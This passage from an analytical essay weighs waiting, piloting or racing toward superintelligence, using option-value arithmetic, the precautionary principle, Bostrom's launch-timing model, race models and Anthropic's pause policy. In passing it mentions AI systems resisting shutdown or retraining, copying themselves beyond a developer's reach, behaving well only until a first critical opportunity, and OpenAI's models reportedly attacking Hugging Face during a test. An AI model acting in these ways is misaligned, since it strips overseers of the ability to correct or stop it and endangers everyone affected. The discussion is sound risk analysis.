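Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount of development. Outside those conditions, the prospect of learning can favour a larger first step. For example, a firm may have to buy machines before it knows what price its product will fetch, but can hire workers afterwards. If it expects to know the price by the time it hires, it may buy more machines so that it can take full advantage of a high price. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the result still holds in this example if one defines flexibility correctly, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

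### When only building teaches

So far we have assumed that the truth becomes known after one period without anyone looking for it. Usually someone has to investigate, and the case for going ahead depends partly on whether they can do so without building the technology. In Fisher and Hanemann's examples, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil off the Californian coast, but biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone cutting down the forest. They accept that the case for some development is stronger if only development can provide the information, but they think separate research can settle most environmental questions.

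Anthropic claims that safety research needs the most advanced models, which would make AI more like the oil wells. But the automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested ran on an existing model and improved small ones, so people can learn at least some things about alignment from models at the present scale.

When people can learn only by building, they may still be able to start small. Suppose they run the technology at a tenth of its full scale in the first period. If it is safe, they gain 1 and then 10 in the second period. If it is dangerous, they lose 30, discover the danger and stop. This trial is worth

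(0.95 × 11) − (0.05 × 30) = 8.95.

That is much better than going ahead at full scale, and nearly as good as waiting and learning the truth for free. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a venture investor's model of how firms adopt AI, has a similar result: a pilot is better than waiting exactly when what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs. In that model, a firm can always abandon a pilot and lose no more than its cost.

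A trial is useful only if running it at a smaller scale reduces the harm but can still reveal the danger. If even a small version of a dangerous technology could cause the whole loss of 300, the trial would be worth −4.55, and nobody should run it. If the small version were too weak to do any harm, the trial would be safe, but good behaviour in it would not be evidence that the full-scale technology is safe. People worry about both possibilities with superintelligence. Weaker systems may behave well because they have no chance to do otherwise. The real test would then be the first critical try, which is the first time that a system able to cause an irreversible catastrophe is in a position to do so.

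### Small risks that add up

Developers scale AI up in steps, and the step hazards add up. Suppose that each of 20 steps carries a 1% chance of a final catastrophe, and that these chances are independent. The chance of a catastrophe somewhere along the way is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

If each step carries an independent 1% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 18% after 20 steps and about 63% after 100. A developer who judges each step separately might accept a 1% risk every time without considering whether to accept 18%. Keeping the total below 1% over 20 steps would require a risk of no more than about 0.05% per step, or one in 2,000.

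If people could recover from each failure, the same 20 steps would carry an 18% chance of at least one failure that needed repair. What people learned from the first failure would probably make later steps safer, whereas nobody could use the lessons of an unrecoverable one.

The 18% figure assumes that each step adds a separate 1% risk. If the 1% were instead the chance that the whole technology has a single hidden flaw that the first step would expose, the total risk would stay at 1% however many steps followed. Successive AI models probably fall between these extremes, because they share most of their design but gain new abilities.

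A good record is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The chance of 20 safe steps in a row is 82% if each step carries a 1% risk, and still 36% if each carries a 5% risk. Someone who initially thought these two levels of risk equally likely should, after 20 safe steps, still put the chance of the higher one at about 30%.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by doing and learning by waiting in one model. A firm, such as an AI company, chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period, and a regulator sets the rules. The technology is either good or bad for society, and the gain or loss grows as it is scaled up. Both the firm and the regulator learn as the technology is scaled up and as time passes, and the firm knows at least as much as the regulator. Some facts may emerge only with both scale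 and time, such as a side effect that appears after a large system has been in use for years.

In the model, the firm can raise the technology's level or hold it steady, but never lower it. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume this without arguing for it. The assumption matters because a firm that could reduce the level whenever it liked could scale up to find out whether the technology was dangerous, then scale back down after bad news. Instead, every increase permanently commits society to at least that level, so holding back now preserves the option of staying at a lower one.

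The firm cares about society's gains and losses, but gives the gains relatively more weight. In the earlier example, suppose the firm receives the full benefit if the technology is safe but bears only 100 of the 300 lost if it is dangerous. Going ahead now is worth (0.95 × 20) − (0.05 × 100) = 14 to the firm, and waiting is worth 9.5. The firm goes ahead, although society would do better to wait.

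An adaptive speed limit is a cap on the technology's level that the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The firm pays nothing below the cap and may not exceed it. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale the technology if it had direct control and only its own information. In the example, if waiting reveals the truth, the cap would be zero in the first period. In the second, it would rise to full scale after good news and stay at zero after bad news. The model supports a cap, but not necessarily a low one. If waiting taught nothing and nobody could run a trial, the cap would be at full scale from the start, because going ahead immediately would be the best choice available.

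Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that this cap gives society the best possible worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm may privately learn and however much it favours gains over losses. If the firm knows nothing the regulator does not, the regulator can do no better than control the technology directly, and the cap achieves the same result. If the firm knows more, it may choose to go more slowly than the cap allows, for example because its own tests have found a problem. The firm takes losses less seriously than society does, so any reason it has to slow down is an even stronger reason for society. The cap therefore lets society benefit from the firm's private bad news.

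Society does not benefit from private good news in the same way, because a firm that has established that its technology is safe must still wait until the regulator is convinced. The theorem guarantees the policy's performance only in the worst case, so a different policy might do better on average.

Their second theorem concerns whether the regulator would keep its policy. A regulator could reach the same guarantee with more complicated rules, such as payments and charges that vary below the cap, but the firm would know that the regulator could later do better by changing them. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the simple cap is the only policy with the best guarantee that also never gives the regulator a reason to replace it. This is an advantage in a field where developers have abandoned pledges, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause unilaterally. The theorem does not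 rule out a new government with other aims replacing the cap, because the regulator in the model always wants what is best for society.

The model leaves out several things that matter for AI. It has only one firm, so no rival can take the lead while that firm waits. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the limits, who should set them and how to enforce them. In the model, a bad technology does harm at every level above zero, which rules out a technology that is useful at today's scale but disastrous at a larger scale. A catastrophe also cannot end the process, so the firm and the regulator go on learning however much harm the technology does.

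The main model also leaves out the chance to fix a problem while waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo add this in an extension, where a bad technology can turn into a good one over time, but does so no more easily at high levels than at low ones. Waiting then has a second benefit, and they say both theorems still hold. The size of this benefit depends on the safety productivity that Gan had to assume.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal. The lessons from scaling are a fair argument for learning by doing. The lack of significant harm is a weaker argument, because a few years without a catastrophe are about as likely if the risk per model is low as if it is moderate. Koh and Sanguanmoo also wrote this in June 2026, before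 OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

### What people cannot take back

Whether a technology's level can only rise depends on what people would have to reverse. Sunstein points out that in one sense every act is irreversible, because nobody can have the same afternoon twice. It is more useful to ask what restoring the earlier situation would cost. Restoration may be cheap, expensive or impossible at any price. People can replant some forests at great expense, for example, but cannot bring back the dead.

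Physical damage is the most familiar kind of irreversible harm. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, and an extinct species is almost certainly gone for good. Sunstein thinks people mind losing a species not only because of its option value but also because they feel they have lost something unique. He argues that this loss differs in kind from other losses, so measuring them all on a single scale distorts what people care about, though he does not mean that a species is infinitely valuable. Using a figure such as 300 to put human extinction on the same scale as ordinary gains raises the same difficulty.

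A company can stop selling a model, but it cannot make other researchers forget a published method or delete copies of the model that people have downloaded. Publication can therefore be irreversible long before it does any harm. The decision to publish is also partly separate from the decision to build, since a developer can build a system without releasing it or explaining exactly how it works.

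Dependence develops more slowly. People may be able to switch a technology off but have arranged their lives around it so fully that doing so would be ruinous. If a hospital lets AI systems do all its scheduling and diagnosis, and its staff lose the skills to take over, returning to the old arrangement gets harder each year. The decision may become irreversible gradually, leaving no obvious moment to object.

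Finally, people can lose the power to decide. This happens when a dictatorship removes every means of replacing it, and it would happen if an AI system could prevent people from switching it off or retraining it. The physical world might be undamaged at first, but nobody could correct even a small mistake. Option value depends on someone being able to use the option, so this loss would remove every option at once.

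The assumption that scaling is irreversible is therefore more accurate for knowledge and the power to decide than for ordinary use. If a model behaves badly in a chat service, the developer can retire it and any harm can usually be undone, but the developer cannot retire a model that has already copied itself beyond the company's reach.

### Keeping decisions correctable

Dependence creates a problem now known as Collingridge's dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who described it in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society could easily change or stop it but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, society depends on the technology so much that changing it is slow and expensive.

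In the example, the dilemma appears as a rise in the loss from withdrawing a failed technology. If the total loss would be 15, people should go ahead now. Going ahead remains the better choice until the loss reaches 190, where waiting to learn the truth is equally good. Above 190, waiting is better. A plan to fix problems as they arise can therefore be right at first and wrong later, even if the technology has not become more dangerous.

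Collingridge thought better forecasting would not solve the problem, because people often do not know what a new technology will do. He advised them to assume that some decisions would turn out to be wrong, and to favour decisions they could correct. This meant looking for signs of error, keeping alternatives available, and preferring systems that they could control and whose failures would do little damage. For AI, this suggests testing a model before publishing it and making sure that some staff can still do the work without it.

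The example gives a rough estimate of what the ability to withdraw is worth. If the alternative is to wait and learn the truth, being able to withdraw for 15 makes going ahead now worth 8.75 more than waiting, so people should be willing to give up as much as 8.75 for that ability. Withdrawal doesn't have to work every time. If a failed withdrawal means the full loss of 300, going ahead now beats waiting as long as withdrawal works at least 39% of the time. But if the full loss is 3,000, withdrawal has to work 94% of the time, and the required reliability rises with the size of the loss. Developers who rely on correcting their mistakes therefore need to show that they can do so often enough given the size of the possible loss, not just that they usually can.

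### The precautionary principle and its paradox

Many laws and treaties treat irreversible harm as a reason for special caution, based on the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. Under the weak version in the Rio Declaration, adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage because full scientific certainty is lacking. Few people object to this, but it gives no rule for when a government should stop a technology.

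One strong version of the precautionary principle, which Steel favours with some qualifications in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, says that people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible way for it to lead to catastrophe. This version needs no estimate of how likely the catastrophe is. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) explains that people generally think the principle applies where nobody can assign probabilities or build an accurate predictive model. Losing control of a superintelligence is a good candidate for such a case. If so, a real decision-maker would not have a number like the 5% in the example.

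Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, objected that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. If a government stops a new drug because it might be dangerous, patients who needed it may die, and their deaths are irreversible too. Countries that burn less coal and oil to slow climate change may build more nuclear power stations, which also carry irreversible risks. People who don't notice this problem are usually looking at only one of the dangers.

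In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) nevertheless defends a narrower principle: when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how likely or how large it is, they should pay something for the option of preventing it later. This turns Arrow and Fisher's reasoning into a rule for governments. It avoids paralysis because a government can compare what it pays with what it protects. For a new technology, keeping options open usually means holding back, but for climate change it may mean cutting emissions early, before the gases accumulate.

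Steel tries to save a stronger version of the precautionary principle. According to the review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he treats the principle partly as a rule for choosing how to make decisions, which excludes any method that scientific uncertainty could paralyse. He also requires the precaution to be proportional to the danger and, in particular, to pass the same test as the activity it restricts. If a plausible route to catastrophe is enough to condemn a technology, and banning it has an equally plausible route to catastrophe, then that version of the principle cannot recommend the ban. People then have to find a weaker precaution, or require stronger evidence or a worse harm before the principle applies.

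This answers the charge of paralysis, because the same test will not always rule out both going ahead and waiting. People still have some freedom to choose the version of the test that gives the answer they wanted, but they can limit that freedom by deciding what evidence and harm the test requires before they look at the case.

For AI, Steel's test gives different results for different kinds of pause. If one careful company stops, a more careless rival might build the dangerous system first, so stopping could plausibly lead to catastrophe too. A version of the principle that rules out superintelligence just because it could plausibly cause catastrophe might therefore fail to justify the company's stopping. That route to catastrophe is much less plausible if every developer stops under enforceable rules. The same principle could then support a general halt, unless the halt led to some other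 catastrophe that AI would have prevented.

In the two-period example, even a small risk from waiting can change the decision. Suppose waiting carries some chance of a loss of 300 that going ahead now would have prevented. Once that chance exceeds about 1.8%, going ahead now is again the better choice, even though waiting would have revealed the truth about the technology.

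## What waiting costs

While some developers wait to build superintelligence, people keep dying of conditions it might have cured, and other developers keep building it. The deaths would continue even if the whole world agreed to wait. Competition is a problem only when some developers stop and others don't, but it may be the bigger problem for a single company.

### Deaths that superintelligence might prevent

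A technology's background risk is the deaths and dangers that continue if it is not built. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and he expects an aligned superintelligence to find cures and rejuvenation treatments far faster than people could. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery, such as the first heart transplants, for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because anyone can safely refuse to play.

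His calculation counts only people who are already alive. In its simplest version, they can launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, they have 40 years left on average. With a successful launch, they have about 1,400, because he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

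(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence would extend the remaining 40 years only to 60, the condition becomes (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and x must be below one third.

The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life afterwards is twice as good, the one-third threshold rises to two thirds, but the 97% threshold rises only to about 99%.

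The high threshold comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. It doesn't measure how dangerous AI is, and anyone who doubts the medicine will get a much lower figure. The calculation also treats every added year as equally valuable. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that killed them on tails and doubled their remaining life, plus a small bonus, on heads. His later versions give less weight to years added to an already long life.

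### How long to wait

People could also launch later, when safety research has made a launch less dangerous. In Bostrom's timing model, the chance of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year, while 2.5% of people (one in 40) die each year of other causes. The wait that gives the longest life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the continuous rate at which that risk falls. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once. The table gives his results for a starting risk of 50%, with the remaining risk at launch worked out from the same formula.

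| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 50% |
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |
| 99% | 1 year | 0.5% |

An early launch is best when safety progress is very slow or very fast, and the longest waits are best when it is in between. When progress is very slow, waiting lowers the risk too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime. If the risk of failure is 50% and falls by 1% of its value each year, launching today gives each person a 50% chance of the long life. Launching next year would succeed with a probability of 50.5%, but only 97.5% of people would live to see it, so each person's chance would fall to about 49%. When progress is very fast, researchers soon remove most of the danger, and waiting longer adds little.

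The model's best wait is stable only if safety research makes fast progress. If risk falls by 1% a year, the best wait goes from zero to 29 years when people value each future year 3% less than the one before. It drops back to zero if life after the launch is also twice as good, and rises to 4.4 years if added years are worth less in a long life. If risk falls by 50% a year, the wait stays between 3.2 and 3.9 years under the same changes.

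Bostrom also considers when to pause. He expects moderate safety progress until developers have a system capable of AGI, then much faster progress because researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. The fastest progress might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of slower but still productive work before the easy problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best pause comes just after AGI becomes possible and lasts from a few months to a few years, and it can even be worth speeding up beforehand to reach that period sooner.

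The burst of progress is an assumption, and without it Gan's case for pausing early may be stronger. The advice also assumes that a system is harmless until its developer launches it. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, before launch, and a more capable system might do irreversible damage while researchers were still studying it. In that case the first critical try would come at the start of the pause, and developers would have lost the time to prepare for it by moving so quickly.

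### Whose loss counts

A simpler version of the timing problem shows how much depends on what people are trying to protect. Suppose a launch today would fail with a probability of 50%, and this risk halves every two years. People want the best possible chance of surviving until a launch that goes well. If they face a background hazard h, waiting a little longer lowers their chance of getting that far at the rate h. It also improves the odds of the launch itself, at a rate of r × risk/(1 − risk), where r is about 0.35 a year for a risk that halves every two years. They should wait until the two rates are equal, which happens when

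risk / (1 − risk) = h / r.

For an individual, h is the chance of dying in a given year. If h is 2.5%, the right side is about 0.07, so people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 6.7%, which takes about six years.

Now suppose that only humanity's survival matters. Ordinary deaths no longer count against waiting, because later generations replace the dead, so h is now the yearly chance that something other than AI wipes everyone out. If that chance is 0.1%, people should wait until the risk of launching falls to about 0.3%, which takes about 15 years. That is two and a half times as long as in the first case, even though the technology, the odds and the pace of research are the same.

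Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5% a year is also too high for the next few years. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the 8.2 billion people alive. The constant rate gives the right average lifespan but puts many deaths too early, since most people alive today will die decades from now. With a rate of 0.8%, the best wait for an individual is about nine years.

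The next table compares these waits by number of deaths. It assumes a safe launch would end deaths from other causes at once, and leaves out births.

| Wait | Risk at launch | Deaths from other causes during the wait | Expected deaths from a failed launch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 4.1 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 6 years | 6.3% | 370 million | 510 million | 880 million |
| 9 years | 2.2% | 560 million | 180 million | 740 million |
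| 15 years | 0.3% | 930 million | 20 million | 950 million |

Nine years is the best of these waits for people alive today, and launching at once is by far the worst. Someone who also cares about future generations will regard extinction as worse than 8.2 billion deaths. If they consider it ten times as bad as that, a nine-year wait is as bad as about 2.4 billion deaths and a 15-year wait is as bad as about 1.2 billion, so the longer wait is better.

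Waiting causes heavy losses, and a proposal for a long pause should count them. But these losses support an immediate launch only if the risk is already low, safety research achieves very little, or people care much more about the coming years than about later ones.

### The replies to Bostrom

Many readers objected that Bostrom had left out future people. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom found the omission especially odd because Bostrom's earlier work on the far future helped to found longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in present decisions. Bostrom says in his paper that he leaves that perspective for later work. Haggstrom calls this statement a kind of deniability clause, because it would let Bostrom disown any reckless conclusion that others drew from his calculation.

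Bostrom replied that he does not think people should consider only those already alive. He wanted to work out what follows from one part of a more complicated morality, and he added that voters and governments give far more weight to living citizens than to everyone who might ever exist. That is a fair defence of the method, but as one reader pointed out, the paper's conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy without repeating that the analysis considers only people already alive. Policymakers may remember the analogy better than this condition.

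People alive today also care about more than their own survival. Bostrom argues that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for parents an earlier one, so the two roughly cancel out. A wish for humanity to continue favours waiting, and no similar concern offsets it. Another reader tested how much that wish would matter by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait in Bostrom's model is eight months. Giving up that 10% extends the wait to 11 years, which lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6% and still leaves people with an expected 1,008 years of life.

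Others asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. If medicine could slow ageing without it, people could wait for a safer launch and still be alive to benefit. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. In the paper, he says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching. He thinks progress has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

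One critic replied that the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it explores many rates of safety progress. The omission matters because, in the simplified example, if medicine reduced everyone's yearly chance of dying to that of a healthy twenty-year-old, the best wait for an individual would rise from 6 years to about 16. That is slightly longer than the wait that best protects humanity's survival, so most of the conflict between the two aims would disappear. Spending on medicine for ageing might therefore allow more time for safety research as well as lengthen lives.

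The 97% threshold drew the strongest reactions. One reader compared it with a plan to kill 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Someone who did not know which group they would be in would have the same life expectancy under this plan as under a 97% chance of extinction, and most people would find the plan monstrous. The reader added that the extinction gamble is worse in one respect, because the plan leaves survivors who can have descendants.

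Bostrom answered that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable based on his calculation. The calculation shows only that going ahead raises life expectancy at risks up to that level, and it leaves out much else, including how the benefits are distributed. He also thought deliberately killing part of the population might be morally different from letting technology progress, and noted that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. Haggstrom adds that the paper does not discuss whether people would consent to the risk, and good odds don't show that they would.

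### Growth against extinction

A case for haste could rest on higher incomes instead of longer lives. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, examines this case in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, a planner can run an AI that makes the economy grow faster but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner chooses when to switch the AI off and keeps the income gained up to that point.

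Suppose an AI raises income by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times a year's income. Running the AI for another year then exposes them to a risk equivalent to losing 6% of their income, but raises their income by 10%, so they should run it. As people get richer, however, they value extra income less relative to staying alive. Once they value a year of life at ten times a year's income, the risk is equivalent to losing 10% of their income, which equals the gain, and they should stop.

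How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, the planner should run the AI for 40 years, which raises income 55-fold and carries a total extinction risk of about 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much well-being as the one before, the planner should stop after about four and a half years, with income up by 57% and a total risk of about 4%. People who agree about the growth and the danger could still disagree widely about how much risk to accept, just because they value wealth differently.

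In Jones's model, as Bostrom summarizes it, the tolerable risk is much higher if AI also reduces death rates. As people get richer, extra consumption loses value faster than extra years of life do. Both models therefore suggest that the case for taking a large risk of extinction depends much more on medicine than on income. That case would be much weaker if a slower or more limited AI could provide most of the medicine.

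In earlier work, *Life and Growth* (2016), Jones treated safety as a luxury good, meaning that people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer. A rich society may then do best to slow its growth, or to direct its inventors towards saving lives. Leopold Aschenbrenner drew a different lesson from the same idea in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020). He suggested that humanity is in a dangerous period, able to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection, and that faster growth could shorten this period. Whether faster growth would make humanity safer depends largely on whether the danger comes from the passing of time or from the growth itself. Growth seems the more likely source for a technology whose main danger comes with each advance.

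### "Others will build it anyway"

A developer could accept that the world should wait and still go on, because its rivals will not wait. The argument is valid only under certain conditions, which simple arithmetic can show. Suppose a rival's system would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a more careful developer's system would have a 10% chance. The careful developer has a 30% chance of finishing first. If it joins the race, the overall risk is

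(0.3 × 10%) + (0.7 × 20%) = 17%.

Joining lowers the risk by three percentage points, which is the chance of finishing first (0.3) multiplied by the safety advantage (10 points). But another competitor may also make the race faster. Joining therefore reduces the overall risk only if

chance of finishing first × safety advantage > risk added by speeding up the race.

Even a small acceleration can cancel out the gain. If safety research halves the risk every two years, and the rival would have launched six months later without the extra competition, its risk would have fallen from 20% to 16.8%, slightly below the 17% with both in the race. The argument therefore requires that the rival would have launched just as soon without that competition, not only that it would have launched anyway.

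The two factors on the left also work against each other, because precautions take time and a developer that becomes more careful usually becomes less likely to finish first. Each developer also has to judge its own safety advantage. If every company thinks it is ten points safer than the others, most of them are wrong, and the race may be more dangerous than any of them expects.

Stopping could also affect how fast a company's rivals progress. It could slow them, because a company makes it easier for others to follow when it publishes its methods, trains researchers and shows investors that the technology works. But the company's researchers and funding may also go to those rivals, which could speed them up. Either effect could outweigh the three points in the example, and both are hard to measure.

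### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition affects safety when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The chance of catastrophe is 1 minus the winner's safety level. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 is equally happy with any safe winner, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a catastrophe.

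Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and one leads by 0.2. At full enmity, the leader can stay ahead only with a safety level of 0.2 or lower, because the second team could overtake a safer leader by cutting its own safety. At a safety level of 0.2, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4 and stay ahead. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, and it would rather lose to a safer rival than win with such a dangerous system. At an enmity of 0.2, the leader can be completely safe. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

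More competitors make the race more dangerous here, because the leader usually has a smaller lead. If each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average lead is one third with two teams, one quarter with three and one sixth with five. At full enmity, the average chance of catastrophe rises from 67% to 75% and then to 83%. A third team adds about eight percentage points of risk. If it finished first a third of the time, it would need to be 25 points safer than the others to offset that, and being safer would make it less likely to finish first.

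Knowing more about the competition can also increase the danger. If neither of two teams knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 at full enmity, so the chance of catastrophe is 50% instead of 67%. Cutting a precaution only slightly improves a team's chance of winning when it cannot see its rivals, but may decide the race when it can see a rival just behind. So it could be dangerous for companies to publish how far ahead they are, even if publishing their safety records would help.

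These percentages describe a hypothetical race and are not forecasts. The model assumes that only one team can win, that every precaution slows its team down, and that companies cannot make agreements. In practice, some safety work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. The model does show that competition can produce a very dangerous system even when every team wants to avoid a catastrophe, and that reducing hostility between the teams may do as much good as slowing one of them down.

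### Stopping alone and stopping together

Whether stopping is futile depends on what other developers do. Suppose a developer thinks its rival is less careful and estimates the chance of catastrophe as follows.

| | The rival goes on | The rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| The developer goes on | 20% | 14% |
| The developer stops | 22% | 10% |

If the rival continues, the developer raises the risk from 20% to 22% by stopping. If the rival stops, the developer lowers the risk from 14% to 10% by stopping too. The developer can therefore be right that stopping alone would increase the risk, and also that both should stop. If the rival sees the situation the same way, each may continue only because it expects the other to.

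In this case the developer and its rival need reliable information about each other more than they need punishment. The developer should stop if it thinks the chance that its rival will stop too is more than one in three. Neither has a reason to break the agreement later, as long as it cares only about the risk and can check that the other is keeping its word.

Profit and power can give a developer a reason to go on even if its rival stops. Suppose the developer values being the only company to go on as much as a six-point reduction in risk. If the rival stops, going on now counts as an 8% risk for the developer, which is better than the 10% from stopping too. If the rival goes on, going on is still better, because the risk is 20% rather than the 22% from stopping alone. The developer will go on whatever the rival does, and so will a rival with the same preferences. They end up at 20%, although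 both would have preferred 10%. Mutual trust is no longer enough, and someone has to penalize breaking the agreement.

The leading company can pause for a while without anyone else's help. Bostrom finds such a pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks leads last only a few months and that it is unclear who is ahead. A few months might cover the period of fastest safety progress in his model, but not the slower year after it. Companies in one country could pause for longer if they stopped together. If the AI Futures Project's guess of a one-year lead over China is right, American companies have a longer lead over China than any one of them has over the next.

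A joint pause can also go wrong. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen:

- Developers could move the work to less cooperative countries or into secret programmes.
- Governments could exempt their armed forces, leaving the most dangerous research to the military.
- Chips and algorithms could go on improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends.
- A temporary halt could become permanent, and the body that enforces it could become oppressive.

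One reader dismissed most of the list as straw men and said that a pause might have been too early in 2023 but was unlikely to be in 2026. The list is more useful for designing a pause than for ruling out every pause. For instance, inspecting large data centres would make secret programmes harder to run, and a limit that included military projects would remove the second problem. Bostrom himself suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level as they approached dangerous systems, both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest centres were idle.

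### From a pledge to pause to a call for pacing

Anthropic changed its own rules in the direction the race argument would predict. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under a new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

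This resembles the leader's position in the race model, where a team can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. If stopping without a lead would hand control to a more careless developer, the new rule is better than the old one. But it restricts the company least when the race is closest, which is also when the danger is greatest in the model. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in judging its lead to be small. Outsiders would find that judgment hard to check, while they could much more easily verify that the company had kept an unconditional pledge.

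The old pledge may have been too demanding, but Anthropic could still have made a firm promise without committing to pause alone. It could have promised to pause if its main rivals did the same and independent inspectors confirmed it. Anthropic would have lost nothing by this promise if the rivals refused, and any rival that also wanted to stop would have had a reason to agree.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, about two months after an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the call and promised to match that commitment,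 and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

The essay marks a change of emphasis. Haggstrom had criticised Amodei's earlier *The Adolescence of Technology* for describing many frightening dangers while insisting that advancing capabilities was the only option. He worried that Amodei saw himself as a hero leading humanity to safety, and thought ambition motivated him more than profit. If that is right, the table above understates how much Amodei would give up by stopping. He would then find it easier to call for others to slow down than to accept a rule that let someone else lead.

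ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can sometimes wait even if its rivals don't. But if each company decides how long to wait, it will probably wait least when it has the most to lose by waiting, and a rival can't rely on that delay when deciding whether to slow down too.

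The essay does not fully answer the charge that the MisAnthropic Statement made two months later. Outside evaluators can discover that a company is taking a dangerous step, but they slow nobody down unless they have the power to stop it or the companies have agreed in advance what will happen after such a finding. Verdon's objection that Anthropic might lock its rivals into safety requirements is also a difficulty, because a limit on everyone's speed protects whoever is ahead when it begins.

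Amodei's proposal is still consistent with continuing for now, because wanting everyone to slow down does not commit a company to slowing down alone. But the proposal weakens the excuse that others will build superintelligence anyway. Once the heads of several leading companies have publicly said they want a slower pace, each has more reason to believe the others would stop too. A company that still continues at full speed should then be able to say which rival refused to slow down and what terms it offered that rival.

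## Who bears the risk and who may accept it

A developer may be right that its rivals would build superintelligence anyway, but it still owes an explanation to everyone its own system could kill, most of whom take no part in the race. A climber on a dangerous route risks his own life, and good odds may be reason enough for him to go. Someone who drives fast past a school imposes a risk on the children, and his own good odds do not justify it to them, even though he could be hurt too.

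*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) gives the example of a taxi that reaches a canal bridge after it has begun to lift. In the car are a passenger and two close relatives. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The passengers decline. For someone with 40 years left to live, the jump would shorten their life by an average of 146 days.

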